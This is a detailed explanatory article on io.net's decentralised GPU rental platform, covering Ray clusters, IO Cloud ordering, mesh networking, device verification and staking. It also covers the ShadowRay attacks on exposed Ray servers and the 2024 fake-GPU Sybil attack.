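# The technical architecture of io.net: Ray clusters, IO Cloud and IO Worker

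## What io.net is and how Ray divides work among machines

io.net is a company that rents out computing power, chiefly on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The hardware belongs to others: data centres, cryptocurrency miners, people with a gaming PC at home. These suppliers use a product called IO Worker, which enrols a machine with the company and shows the owner its status and earnings. io.net calls an enrolled machine a device. Renters order and manage computing through a second product, IO Cloud. According to Solana Compass' *io.net*, an outside summary from August 2026, the company also sells pay-per-use access to open AI models (IO Intelligence) and a service through which AI agents rent machines themselves (Agent Cloud).

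io.net's original design was more ambitious than renting out single machines, because it joined devices in different places into one cluster. A cluster is a group of computers that work on the same program. io.net built its clusters with Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. Renters could still order a Ray cluster themselves according to the October 2025 version of *Start Using IO Cloud*, but by December 2026 io.net set one up only on request.

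io.net says in *Company Origins* that until June 2022 it built only automated trading systems for US stocks and cryptocurrencies. The software had to follow prices for more than 1,000 stocks and 150 cryptocurrencies, keep testing and adjusting its strategies, and place orders for over 30,000 clients within 200 milliseconds of a market event. The developers report that with Ray they built the backend in under 60 days instead of six months or more.

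Renting an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, still cost over $80 a day (about $3.30 an hour), and the team needed more than 50 of them for some 25 days a month, at a monthly cost of about $100,000. The company dates the start of its GPU network to a February 2023 hackathon for Solana, a public blockchain. It says its trading system consisted largely of separate calculations for separate stocks and clients. Such calculations are easy to spread over many machines, while training one large AI model is much harder to spread. io.net later offered its clusters for both kinds of work.

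io.net uses Solana for payments and bookkeeping. According to the December 2026 version of *Start Using IO Cloud*, renters pay with IO Credits, which they buy by card or, through Solana, with USDC (a token pegged to the dollar) or the company's own token, IO. Suppliers receive IO when someone rents their device, and also as an hourly "block reward" for keeping an eligible device available. io.net records bookings and payments on the blockchain, but the renter's program runs on the suppliers' devices, and Ray moves its tasks and data between them without involving Solana. A Solana record is therefore evidence that money moved, but not that a GPU did the work. io.net's documentation was also inconsistent about payments in August 2026, describing escrow by smart contract in one place and payment in IO as a way to avoid escrow in another.

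### A pool of unlike machines

io.net looks for hardware that already exists and stands idle. Independent data centres are one source, and the company puts their average utilisation in the United States at only 12 to 18%. It also draws on other networks that pay hardware owners in tokens, such as Filecoin (storage) and Render (graphics rendering). Miners came into the picture when the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave up mining in 2022 and left many of them with racks of GPUs and little income from them. For these owners io.net wrote *Install on HiveOS*, a guide to enrolling a machine that runs HiveOS, an operating system for mining rigs. The owner downloads a setup script, reboots, starts io.net's software with one command and checks that two of its containers are running. A container is a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs.

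io.net also uses private computers. In August 2026 its list of supported hardware ranged from the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, to Nvidia's H200 and B200 data-centre GPUs, and included Apple's M3 and M4 computers. The launch command that io.net published for Macs in April 2025 turns GPU use off, so they serve only as CPUs. The company has estimated that consumer cards make up 90% of the world's GPU supply, but it says most of its own pool (tens of thousands of GPUs by its 2024 count) is in data centres and mining facilities, contrary to the popular picture of a supercomputer made of home PCs.

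A renter who runs one program on a dozen of these devices may have to deal with differences in memory, speed and drivers. The supported cards include a Tesla V100 with 16 GB of memory and an A100 with 80 GB, and work that fills the A100's memory will not fit on the V100. If the program gives both cards equal shares, the faster one finishes early and waits. io.net lists outdated drivers and outdated versions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, among the common reasons why devices fail its checks. It also advises owners of more than three GPUs to use Linux because such machines fail intermittently under Windows. Containers help because every device can run the same libraries, but each owner is still responsible for the driver.

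Containers don't solve the connection problem created by home routers, which typically allow outgoing connections but drop unsolicited incoming ones, so two PCs in different homes can't connect to each other without extra setup. The owner may also switch the machine off, or it may go to sleep. io.net's troubleshooting advice for Windows includes changing the sleep settings to keep the network connection alive.

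### Head node, worker nodes, tasks and actors

Ray can handle part of this mixture because it was designed for uneven work. *Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a system for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often in simulation. Such a program runs many simulations, lasting from milliseconds to hours, trains a model on the results and uses the model to choose what to try next. Only some of these steps need GPUs.

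A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes, which are unrelated to the IO Worker product. Ray's *Key Concepts* (July 2026 version) describes the head node as a machine like the others that also runs the cluster's management processes. These include a process that keeps the cluster's central records, an autoscaler that adds and removes machines, and the driver, which runs the user's main program. Worker nodes carry out the pieces of work that the program distributes.

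A piece of work in Ray can be a task, which is a single function call. A task keeps no state after it finishes, and its output depends only on its inputs, so any machine with the right hardware can run it and another can repeat it after a failure. Work that needs to keep state between calls, such as a simulator in the middle of a game or a copy of a model loaded on a GPU, runs in an actor, a process that stays on one machine and handles calls one after another. The programmer can specify what a task or actor requires, such as one GPU.

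Ray keeps inputs and results in the object store, an area of shared memory on each machine. It never changes an object once stored, so several machines can hold copies without synchronizing them. Each object must fit on a single machine. A Ray cluster does not combine GPU memory either, so ten 16 GB cards do not work as one 160 GB card. If a model is too large for any one device, the renter's program or a library such as PyTorch has to split it. Remote GPUs also do not appear on the head node as local devices. In a September 2025 copy of *IOG Architecture*, io.net tells renters to list them with Ray's own `ray status` command instead of the usual Nvidia tool.

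Which machine gets a task depends on two levels of scheduler. Every machine has a local scheduler that tries to run new tasks on the spot. If its queue is too long, or the machine lacks a GPU that the task needs, it forwards the task to a global scheduler. That scheduler considers all machines with suitable hardware and picks the one with the lowest estimated wait:

*estimated wait = (tasks in queue × average task time) + (size of missing inputs ÷ average bandwidth)*

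Distance affects the last term, the time needed to transfer missing input. Transferring 1 GB takes about 0.3 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the link speed in the larger tests by Moritz and colleagues. It takes 32 seconds at 250 megabits per second, the minimum upload speed io.net gave for suppliers in August 2026. Placement matters even inside one data centre. When Moritz and colleagues placed tasks without regard to where their data lay, tasks with inputs of 10 to 100 MB took 10 to 100 times longer.

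### One function call from start to finish

io.net introduces renters to Ray with a function that adds 1 to a number. The version here adds two matrices, `a` and `b`, because Moritz and colleagues trace that case through the whole system.

```python
import ray

@ray.remote
def add(a, b):
    return a + b

future = add.remote(a, b)   # returns at once
c = ray.get(future)         # waits for the sum
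```

The line `@ray.remote` lets the function run on another machine, `.remote` sends the call, and `ray.get` fetches the result. Suppose `a` is on machine 1, where the driver runs, and `b` is on machine 2.

1. When the program starts, Ray enters `add` in the central records and distributes it to the worker processes throughout the cluster.
2. The call `add.remote(a, b)` immediately gives the driver a future, a claim ticket for a result that does not exist yet. The driver carries on with its next line.
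3. The local scheduler on machine 1 forwards the task to the global scheduler, which looks up where the inputs are and chooses machine 2, since `b` is already there.
4. Machine 2 has no copy of `a`. It finds the location in the central records and copies `a` over from machine 1.
5. A worker process on machine 2 reads both matrices from shared memory, adds them and stores the sum, `c`. The object store then enters the location of `c` in the central records.
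6. The driver has meanwhile reached `ray.get`. Machine 1 finds no `c` in its own store or in the records, so it registers a request for notice. Once the entry appears, it copies `c` from machine 2 and `ray.get` returns.

This is a very roundabout way to do a single addition. It becomes worthwhile when the driver sends out hundreds of calls before it needs the first answer, and when each call takes much longer than the messages around it. Ray's developers have changed the internal bookkeeping since 2017, but a user's program still makes these calls in this order.

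The central records also show which function produced each result, and from what inputs, so Ray can recompute whatever is lost when a machine fails. In one test, Moritz and colleagues killed 2 of 10 machines, which were running 400 of the 2,000 actors. Ray rebuilt those actors on the other eight machines in about 70 seconds, starting from saved checkpoints. It had to repeat 500 calls, compared with 10,000 without checkpoints. This may be Ray's most useful feature for a network whose suppliers can disconnect at any moment, although in io.net's clusters it covers the loss of worker nodes but not of the head node.

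Slow machines, known as stragglers, are harder to deal with than dead ones. A program can call `ray.wait` to proceed with the first few results, which works for a set of independent simulations but not for a calculation that needs every result before the next step. Ray's developers acknowledged in 2017 that it lacked the tools older data-processing systems had for handling stragglers.

### What Ray requires of its network

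Moritz and colleagues ran all their experiments on Amazon's cloud. In one, 16 machines performed an all-reduce, an operation in which every machine contributes its own numbers and receives the total. Distributed training often depends on this operation. With 25-gigabit links, an all-reduce on 1 GB of data took about 1.2 seconds. When they added a few milliseconds of scheduling delay to each task, performance fell by nearly half. A slow network connection would hold up the next step in much the same way. io.net's August 2026 requirements allowed suppliers a ping, the round-trip time for a message, of up to 30 milliseconds.

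Ray also needs a network on which everyone can be trusted. According to Ray's *Security* guide, as of August 2026, Ray executes whatever code it receives, and protection has to come from outside the cluster. Anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard or job service can run programs on the machines. Encrypting the traffic does not replace an isolated network, and Ray does not protect jobs in the same cluster from each other. Ray had no built-in access tokens until version 2.52.0, and io.net's software is based on the earlier version 2.3.0, according to its documentation.

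io.net breaks both conditions. Its devices may be in different countries, on ordinary internet connections. The parties are strangers: a supplier runs code from someone unknown, and the renter sends code and data to a machine in someone else's hands. The company's remedy is an encrypted private network around each cluster, which should keep outsiders away from Ray's ports. But it cannot make a supplier's internet connection any faster, and the supplier's machine is inside it.

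### io.net's own software, and who runs it

Ray manages the work within a cluster, but io.net needs other software to track who owns each device, who has booked it and who is owed money. The company documented this software as a stack of layers in August 2026. Renters and suppliers use a web portal. An API (the interface through which programs exchange requests) sits behind a firewall and a login service and connects the portal to a backend that manages devices and clusters, watches for faults and calculates bills. A central Postgres database holds the records, and a message queue, RabbitMQ, passes on jobs that can run in the background. The bottom layer is the pool of devices, which run the renters' work in containers.

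The backend also includes IO-SDK, which io.net describes as a fork of Ray 2.3.0, a copy of Ray's code that the company develops separately. It is hard to tell how far IO-SDK has departed from the original, because the features io.net lists for it (parallel functions, in-memory storage, automatic scaling and support for PyTorch) are all in ordinary Ray too. But *IOG Architecture* states that the company's Ray clusters cannot scale automatically.

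io.net calls itself decentralised, and for the hardware that is fair. Coordination is another matter. The company's backend decides which devices qualify, groups them into clusters and credits their owners, and suppliers reach io.net's renters only through it. Management acknowledged in 2024 that it had built the network as a centralised entity, for the sake of stability and growth, and promised to hand decisions to the community gradually. The design documented two years later still ran through the company's own portal and database. If those fail, new orders can stop everywhere, however many GPUs are still switched on.

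## How IO Cloud assembles and runs a cluster

Before io.net moved Ray clusters to its sales staff, renters ordered them through a form on IO Cloud. io.net's guide to the form, *Deploy Ray Cluster*, was still online in May 2026. An order goes like this:

1. The renter selects Ray and then a cluster type. General is for prototypes, Inference for running finished models with short response times, and Train for training and fine-tuning.
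2. The renter names the cluster and picks a security level. The only one available was end-to-end encryption of the traffic between GPUs. io.net marked another, for customers bound by SOC 2 (an auditing standard) or HIPAA (the US health-privacy law), as "coming soon".
3. The renter picks one or more countries, perhaps because the law requires data to stay there, or to be near the people who will use the model.
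4. The renter picks one of four connectivity tiers, io.net's classes of internet speed.
5. The renter picks an Nvidia GPU model, or an Apple or AMD CPU.
6. The renter picks a base image, meaning the software that comes preinstalled. Ray was the only choice, though io.net had announced others, including the game engine Unreal Engine 5.
7. The form shows the "master", io.net's name here for the head node, which the company has already configured.
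8. The renter enters the number of GPUs and a duration in hours, days or weeks, checks the total and pays by card or through Solana.

The choice of GPU model probably matters more than the cluster type. io.net describes the cluster types only by purpose and mentions no difference in hardware or networking. The form takes one GPU model per order, so a standard Ray cluster avoids pairing a 16 GB card with an 80 GB one. io.net had a variant called Mega-Ray for renters who wanted a wider selection.

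Renters pay for a fixed number of GPUs for a fixed time before the cluster starts. They can extend a running cluster but can't renew one that has finished. When the time is up, they lose access to the notebook, the editor and the dashboard, so they need to copy their results elsewhere before then.

### The head node and the private network

io.net puts the head node in a data centre that it has selected for reliability and security, and uses the rented devices as worker nodes. This makes sense, since a gaming PC that might go to sleep would be a bad place for the renter's main program and the cluster's records.

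The country chosen in step 3 applies to the GPUs, and the guide includes no promise that the head node will be in the same country. Any result that the main program fetches travels to the head node, so a renter with strict data-residency rules would have to ask where that node is. Communication is also slower when a Ray program's driver runs in one data centre and its tasks run in other people's buildings. io.net warns users of its Kubernetes clusters (Kubernetes is an open-source system for running containers on many machines) about the same problem, because their coordinating machines are in a separate cloud from the GPUs.

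io.net then connects the machines through a mesh VPN, an encrypted private network in which every machine can connect directly to every other. A conventional VPN sends all traffic through a central gateway, so two devices in Berlin might exchange data by way of Virginia. The mesh avoids the detour. Among *n* machines it allows *n*(*n* − 1)/2 direct connections, which comes to 28 for eight machines and 4,950 for a hundred.

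Home routers block unsolicited connections, so mesh VPNs commonly use a helper server to tell each machine the other's public address. Both machines then send each other messages at the same moment, and each router lets the other machine's messages in because they look like replies. When that fails, a relay has to carry the traffic. In its description of its network, io.net does not name the VPN software or explain what happens to devices that cannot connect directly.

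The company advertises "ultra-low latency" for this network, but data still crosses the ordinary internet between suppliers, and encryption adds a little processing at both ends. The mesh includes the suppliers' own devices. In August 2026, io.net's list of future plans still included access rules between these devices, some of which would limit access to the time of a booking, as well as regular audits and logs of network activity.

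### How the renter gets in

The mesh connects the cluster's machines to each other, and the renter reaches the cluster from outside through a reverse tunnel. A machine in the cluster makes an outgoing connection to a server on the internet and keeps it open. The renter's requests travel back along that connection, so nobody has to open a port on the router.

io.net documented two versions in 2026. In the older one, *IO Tunnels* (a copy from May 2026), the supplier's device connects to a server run by io.net. The renter's engineer connects to the same server, which passes the traffic back and forth. io.net was still publishing this description in August.

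By November the company described a different design based on Cloudflare Tunnel, a service from the internet infrastructure company. io.net creates one tunnel for each cluster, and a small program on the head node opens the outgoing connection to Cloudflare's network. Each service on the head node, such as the dashboard, gets its own web address. Requests go to Cloudflare and then through the tunnel to the head node.

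The newer design lets renters connect only to the head node, whereas the older one connected them to individual suppliers' devices, so there are fewer entry points to secure. It also moves the relay from io.net to Cloudflare, which normally decrypts web traffic on its own servers before passing it on, so renters have to trust another company. If Cloudflare had an outage, renters would lose access, although tasks already running in the mesh could continue. io.net changed its documentation between August and November, but it's unclear when it changed the tunnels.

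The renter copies a password from the cluster's page on IO Cloud and uses it to open Jupyter (a notebook in which code runs piece by piece), the code editor VS Code, or Ray's dashboard. In an io.net tutorial, the renter trains a small neural network to recognise items of clothing by pasting a program into Jupyter. Ray splits each batch of 32 pictures between two worker processes. After ten passes through the data, the network classifies 87% of the test pictures correctly.

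### When a machine fails

io.net acknowledges in *IOG Architecture*, which it last updated around January 2025, that the head node is a single point of failure. If nobody can reach it, the whole cluster is lost. The company's answer was to spread head nodes over several partner data centres. An outage at one site would then hit fewer customers, but each cluster would still have only one head node. io.net did better with its Kubernetes clusters, which by default have three coordinating machines, so that the cluster can survive the loss of one. These machines have no GPUs, which keeps the extra cost down.

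Losing a worker node is less serious, since Ray can rerun the node's tasks on healthy devices if the renter's program has suitable retry settings. But the cluster stays smaller for the rest of the booking. If one of eight equal devices fails at the start of a job made of many independent tasks, the other seven need about 14% longer to finish it. A training run set up for exactly eight GPUs may have to stop until someone restarts it with seven.

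How much work the renter then loses depends on checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training. The clothing tutorial saves none, so a failure in the ninth pass would mean starting over. That hardly matters for a small demonstration, but it would be expensive in a run of several days. An io.net marketing guide from early 2026 recommends saving a checkpoint after every pass or two and keeping it outside the cluster, since a local copy disappears with the device.

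### Autoscaling and "self-healing" clusters

In *IOG Architecture*, io.net gives two reasons why its Ray clusters could neither scale automatically nor replace failed devices.

io.net builds a new mesh network for each cluster when the cluster starts, and no device can join it afterwards. The company planned to solve this later with private networks that outlast a single cluster.

The second was payment. Ray's autoscaler is designed for a cloud that supplies a machine on request and bills for it later, but IO Cloud required payment in advance, and the autoscaler does not account for a budget. If a program needed four more GPUs, Ray could request them, but the user would not yet have paid for them. io.net reported that it was working on a version that could handle this.

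Other io.net pages give a very different impression. The October 2025 version of *Start Using IO Cloud* calls the company's clusters "self-healing" and promises high availability, and the wording was still there in December 2026. *IOG*, an introduction to io.net's version of Ray that was online in July 2025, also promised a specialised autoscaler. The marketing guide from early 2026 goes furthest. It presents Ray's own autoscaler as already working on io.net, with a sample configuration that grows from 2 to 16 worker nodes and with billing by the minute. io.net also claims that its mesh VPN has no single point of failure.

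The architecture page is better supported. It explains the mechanism behind each limit, and a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. The order form is also consistent with the page, because the renter enters a single number of GPUs and pays for them in advance. The form has no minimum or maximum for an autoscaler to work between, and nothing in it matches the marketing guide's configuration.

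The claim that there is no single point of failure is true of the VPN alone, since it has no central gateway. But a Ray cluster stops when its head node fails, even if every other connection in the mesh is working. "Self-healing" is fair only in that Ray can rerun lost tasks on the remaining devices.

The architecture page is old, though, and one of its reasons is now weaker. By late 2026 io.net had introduced pay-as-you-go billing, which deducts from a renter's credits during a booking, so extra machines would no longer need a separate payment in advance. The closed mesh is a harder problem. In August 2026 io.net wrote that its network could easily grow to include more devices, but it did not explain how a device would join a running cluster. Its staff now set up Ray clusters to a size agreed with the customer, and could presumably rebuild one by hand after a failure. io.net has not said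 whether these clusters scale automatically.

### ShadowRay

Ray's openness to anyone who can reach it has caused trouble well beyond io.net. Besides the dashboard, Ray has two services for controlling a cluster from another computer, and for years neither required a login by default. The Jobs API lets a user send a packaged program to the cluster. Ray Client keeps a connection open so that a program on the user's own computer can call functions on the cluster.

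*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that by late 2023 attackers were using this to run their own programs on clusters exposed to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz's employer, the security company Oligo, made the attacks public in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. It found thousands of exposed servers that attackers had taken over, mostly to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data.

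Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed four other weaknesses in Ray 2.8.1 but called this one a feature, despite its severity score of 9.8 out of 10, according to the technology news site TechTarget. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, still labels it "disputed" and records Anyscale's position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

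This position has some merit, since strangers can't reach a cluster on an isolated network, but the warning offers little protection when so many operators ignore it. In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz described a second campaign, by different attackers, that may have begun in September 2024. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Not all of these servers are victims, as some are decoys set up by researchers.

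Ray's developers have since moved closer to their critics' position. Ray can require a machine or user to present an access token, which is a shared secret, before connecting to a cluster. This was optional at first, but according to Ray's documentation from November 2026, version 2.61 turns it on by default for every cluster.

io.net's renters probably don't benefit from these tokens. The company's fork of Ray is based on a version that predates them, and version 2.44.0, which the marketing guide mentions, predates them too. A token would also do little against a dishonest supplier. Every machine in the cluster needs a copy, and Ray stores it unencrypted by default, so the owner of a device could probably read it.

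io.net's own response was to switch off both the Jobs API and Ray Client, as it explains in *IOG Architecture*. It gives the ShadowRay attacks as the reason and mentions no break-in on its own clusters. This was a sensible precaution with a real cost to renters. A company that wanted its software to submit a training job every night could no longer use Ray's standard tools for it, and somebody had to log in to the head node and start the job from the notebook or the editor. The marketing guide nevertheless tells renters to use both services, without mentioning that io.net had disabled them.

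The dashboard stayed available behind its password. That password is important because the Jobs API runs alongside the dashboard, according to Ray's security guide.

### From Ray clusters to virtual machines

io.net's range of products changed considerably between October 2025 and December 2026. A virtual machine, the main addition, is a simulated computer that runs on part or all of a physical one. With bare metal, the customer gets the physical machine without that layer. Confidential clusters keep data encrypted in memory while a program uses it.

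| Product | October 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ray cluster | self-service | on request |
| Mega-Ray cluster | self-service | not listed |
| Containers | self-service | self-service |
| Virtual machines | not listed | self-service |
| Bare metal | listed as self-service | on request |
| Kubernetes cluster | "coming soon" | on request |
| Confidential cluster | not listed | on request |

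The October 2025 list was already out of date. In *Bare Metal (Self Serve) Moving Forward*, io.net announced that from 1 October renters could no longer order bare metal themselves. The August 2026 product list still included bare metal but no longer included Ray clusters. It also described virtual machines as physical hardware with "no virtualization layer", which is a contradiction.

As of December 2026, a customer requests a Ray cluster by emailing the sales team with the preferred GPU type and project details. io.net's specialists then size the cluster, set it up and hand it over.

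io.net gives no reason for the change, either in its notice on bare metal or in its description of the new managed services. The new arrangement does avoid several of the problems described above. A single virtual machine needs no mesh between strangers' devices and has no separate head node to lose. Staff can also check a complicated order before anyone pays for it. These are plausible motives, but io.net has not confirmed them.

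Renters can still install Ray on virtual machines themselves, and io.net recommends one of its preconfigured images for distributed computing with frameworks such as Ray. Renters who do this must manage the network, which io.net did in the old Ray clusters. On io.net's own virtual machines, the renter lists the ports to open before the machine starts and can't change them afterwards. Machines from partner companies have all ports open, according to io.net's August 2026 instructions. A renter who starts Ray on one of those without setting up a firewall may create the kind of exposed server that the ShadowRay attackers look for.

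## How IO Worker enrols machines and checks that they are real and online

io.net pays suppliers for keeping a device available, even when nobody rents it. That gives dishonest suppliers a reason to pass off a gaming card as a data-centre GPU, or to register a GPU that doesn't exist. IO Worker therefore has to enrol devices and also keep testing them afterwards.

### From installation to first hire

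The supplier opens an account on the IO Worker portal and runs a launch program on the device. The program starts io.net's software in Docker, a system for running containers. In August 2026 io.net asked for at least 12 GB of memory and a 256 GB solid-state drive, although another page of its documentation listed 500 GB of free disk space. A Windows PC also needed a GeForce RTX 30-series card or newer.

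This setup gives io.net a lot of power over the supplier's machine, because the company's container has access to the Docker socket, the channel through which programs start and stop containers. A program with that access can usually start a container in Docker's "privileged" mode, even though io.net says it doesn't run its own container that way. Suppliers also can't easily inspect the software, which is closed-source according to Own Your Mind, an anonymous website that scores io.net on decentralisation. It would be sensible to enrol a machine that holds nothing private.

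A new device starts as Pending. Over the next 12 hours of running time, or less if all goes well, io.net runs the Proof-of-Work check on it and puts it into trial clusters with other new devices. These clusters can reveal problems that an ordinary speed test misses, such as a router or firewall that keeps the device from reaching the head node or other worker nodes. A device that passes becomes Cluster Ready, and renters can then hire it.

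The portal shows a readiness label, which depends on the tests, and a status label, which describes what the device is doing now. These are the ones that matter most:

| Label | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | readiness | io.net is still testing the device |
| Cluster Ready | readiness | The device has passed the Proof-of-Work check and trial cluster formation |
| Hired | readiness | A renter's cluster is using the device |
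| Not Block Reward Ready | readiness | The device has failed the tests, usually by not joining trial clusters |
| Idle | status | The device works and is waiting for a renter |
| Paused | status | The owner has suspended the device |
| Failed | status | The software did not start, or io.net cannot reach the device |
| Blocked | status | io.net has detected GPU use that it did not authorise |

The owner of a gaming PC may be surprised to see it labelled "Blocked", because io.net expects the whole GPU to be free at all times, even when nobody has rented it. An owner who wants to play a game has to pause the device first. The company also checks for cryptocurrency mining and says it automatically bans devices that do it.

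### Stake and slashing

Suppliers also have to lock up IO tokens as a deposit, or stake, before a device can earn block rewards or take on jobs. *$IO Staking*, an older io.net page, gives this formula:

*stake = 200 IO × number of GPUs × max(1, earning multiplier)*

The earning multiplier is higher for more valuable hardware. The owner of a device with eight H100s, which have a multiplier of 10, must lock up 16,000 IO. A device with four RTX 4070s requires 800 IO, because their multiplier of 0.25 counts as 1. Relative to their actual multipliers, the 4070s therefore require four times as much IO per GPU as the H100s.

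io.net can take part of the stake if a supplier fakes hardware or compromises a renter's data. This is called slashing. The supplier then has a month to contest the decision, and io.net's support staff present their technical evidence. If the supplier loses or doesn't appeal, io.net destroys the tokens. The page names no independent body to hear the appeal, so the company seems to be both accuser and judge.

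A supplier who wants the stake back has to wait 14 days. By August 2026, outsiders could put up part of the stake in return for a share of the rewards, an arrangement called co-staking. Co-stakers had to wait seven days before the 14 days began.

### The hourly Proof-of-Work check

A stake makes cheating more expensive, but io.net still has to detect it. Its main tool is an hourly computing puzzle similar to the one in Bitcoin mining, which the company explains in *What is Proof-of-Work?*:

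1. The device receives a challenge from io.net.
2. It searches for a nonce, a number that solves the challenge by producing a result with, for example, a certain number of zeros at the start. The only practical method is to try one number after another.
3. io.net tests whether the device has as much video memory as it reports.
4. The device submits the nonce.
5. io.net checks the answer, which takes far less work than finding it, and records a pass if it is correct.

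The memory test is necessary because two GPUs can search at about the same speed but be worth very different amounts. For instance, Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 GB or 80 GB of memory, and both versions would do almost equally well on a puzzle that needs little memory.

The check normally keeps a device busy for no more than 15 minutes an hour, which could add up to six hours a day. If another program is using the GPU's memory, the check may fail with an error, which is another reason not to use an enrolled device for other work.

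Luck plays a part too. Suppose a device makes *h* tries per second and each try succeeds with probability *p*. In *t* seconds it makes *ht* tries, and the probability that all of them fail is

*(1 − p)^(ht) ≈ exp(−hpt)*

when *p* is small. The average solving time is 1/(*hp*) seconds. io.net doesn't publish the difficulty of its puzzle, so any example can only be illustrative. If a device needs 3 minutes on average and the limit is 15 minutes, it fails with probability exp(−5), or about once in 150 checks. At 24 checks a day, that would be about five failures a month for a device with nothing wrong with it.

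io.net acknowledges that a correctly configured device can time out by chance. It suggests repeating the setup, but if the cause really was bad luck, waiting for the next check should work just as well.

A cheating machine can also pass by luck. In the same example, a card with half the speed needs 6 minutes on average and fails only exp(−2.5), or about 8%, of its checks. Its chance of passing all 24 checks in a day is only about 13%, compared with 85% for the honest card, so results over a day or a week are much more informative than a single pass. io.net may also measure search speed directly, since it mentions devices with "similar hash rates", but it doesn't explain how.

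Passing the check is reasonable evidence that a device had the reported speed and memory at that moment, but not of where the device is, how good its network connection is, whether it will calculate a renter's results correctly or whether its owner will read the renter's data. A virtual machine with direct access to a real GPU can solve such a puzzle at close to full speed, so the check does not rule out virtual environments, although io.net claims it does.

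Another gap is that io.net never runs the Proof-of-Work check on a hired device, according to its August 2026 documentation. During a rental it relies on what it calls Proof of Time-Lock, software that monitors GPU use and removes processes that don't belong to the renter's job. The word "proof" overstates what this establishes, because the software runs on a computer that the supplier controls.

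io.net doesn't try to verify results at all. Some other networks have validators repeat randomly chosen jobs and compare the answers, a method that io.net considers immature. It argues that it sells GPU time and not finished calculations, so it only needs to show that the GPU was fully available. That is a fair description of the product, but a renter who worries about wrong answers has to repeat some of the work on another device.

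### Uptime records and the 99% claim

io.net also records when devices go offline. *Device Object*, a reference page for developers, defines a daily downtime total for each device and an overall percentage. In its example, a device is down for under five minutes on one day and for 3 hours and 23 minutes on the next, about 14% of that day. The public IO Explorer website shows a device's uptime over the past 30 days, but only the owner can retrieve its job history.

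Even a short outage can lose a device several block rewards. A device needs five hours of continuous uptime to qualify for an hourly reward, and io.net tests its uptime and Proof-of-Work again as the block closes. A one-minute fault every day could lose it about five of the day's 24 rewards, despite uptime above 99.9%. Pausing for a game probably has the same effect, so block rewards are a poor fit for a PC that its owner uses every evening.

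When a hired device goes down or performs badly, io.net deducts part of the supplier's earnings from that job. It calls this slashing too, although the money doesn't come out of the stake.

Uptime also counts toward the Device Reliability Score, which helps outsiders choose devices to co-stake on. Other factors include network stability, past slashing and whether the owner has kept up the required stake. Hardware performance also counts, so a fast GPU can score better than an equally dependable slower one. io.net describes these factors without giving their weights.

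io.net is more definite in its marketing material, where it promises uptime of over 99% and cites 99.2% for the network over 90 days, but it doesn't define network uptime. According to the same material, individual suppliers need only 95% uptime, which allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If a cluster has eight devices with 95% uptime and they fail independently, all eight will be online together only 66% of the time. At 99.2% each, that rises to 94%.

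The marketing material also promises failover to a backup GPU in under 30 seconds, but gives 45 seconds elsewhere on the same page. The technical documentation only partly supports this. In it, io.net calls its clusters "self-healing" and says the other machines take over when one has a problem, which is different from switching to a backup GPU. According to *IOG Architecture*, a Ray cluster could not add a new device once it was running, and the August 2026 guide to virtual machines doesn't describe a standby machine. Downloading a 16 GB checkpoint to another machine would also take over four minutes at 500 megabits per second, the download speed io.net recommends to suppliers. A renter could get much faster failover by keeping a second copy of a service running on another device, but would have to pay for both.

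### The fake GPUs of April 2024

io.net's checks were much weaker in spring 2024. The IO token had not launched yet, so there was no stake to lose, and people expected the company to give tokens to those who had connected GPUs. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, founder Ahmad Shadid reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a sudden spike. This is known as a Sybil attack, in which a few people pose as a great many.

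Attackers also tampered with device records. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* mentions virtualised GPUs and a leak of user IDs, which attackers used to make fake devices appear on io.net's public explorer.

The number of connected GPUs fell from 600,000 to 100,000 after a security update, according to CryptoRank, though reports differ on the figure. Some of the missing devices were probably real, because io.net planned to help suppliers upgrade and restart their machines so they could reconnect.

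Critics, most prominently the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli, questioned whether io.net had anything like the number of GPUs it advertised. The company's chief strategy officer, known as Hushky, admitted serious mistakes but suggested Shkreli had a personal motive. Hushky also said the network was still serving tens of thousands of compute hours a month, The Block reported.

The critics were largely right about the count. By Protos' account of Shadid's statement, reports had put the network at over half a million devices. io.net's tests cut that to 120,000 "verified" devices, but attackers had manipulated that number too. Shadid's final figure was about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and able to join a cluster, or about a tenth of the "verified" devices and less than 3% of the number first reported.

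If all 12,000 GPUs had run around the clock, they would have supplied about 8.6 million hours a month. The tens of thousands of hours Hushky cited in defence would be roughly 1% of that or less, assuming that io.net counted each GPU's hours separately.

io.net changed its system considerably in response. Later in 2024 its new chief executive, Tory Green, announced memory tests, stricter hardware checks and a stake for suppliers. The stake would make an attack on the same scale almost impossible. At 200 IO each, 1.8 million fake GPUs would need 360 million IO, or 72% of all the tokens that existed at launch. It does less against a supplier who exaggerates the specifications of a few real devices. io.net's August 2026 documentation still excluded AMD's Threadripper processors from block rewards because of reports that people had tried to fake them.

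April 2024 is the latest date for which claimed, verified and usable GPU numbers can be compared. Later that year io.net reported "tens of thousands" of Cluster Ready GPUs and promised to have outsiders check its count. Own Your Mind gives a much higher figure, 327,000 "verified" GPUs, but it is a weak source, and "verified" had already proved a poor guide to how many GPUs a renter could use. The Cluster Ready count is the better one to ask for, and by August 2026 io.net was using it for the totals on its explorer's home page.

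### Proof of AI

In 2024 io.net also announced a planned replacement for the nonce puzzle, called "Proof of AI", which it would develop with FLock.io, a platform for decentralised AI training. Okwatch's *io.net Partners with FLock.io to Develop First Proof of AI* describes a system that would keep sending devices AI training tasks and measure the speed and accuracy of their answers. FLock would generate the test data and estimate how well each GPU should perform, given its memory and computing power. Suppliers could earn rewards from both networks for the same work.

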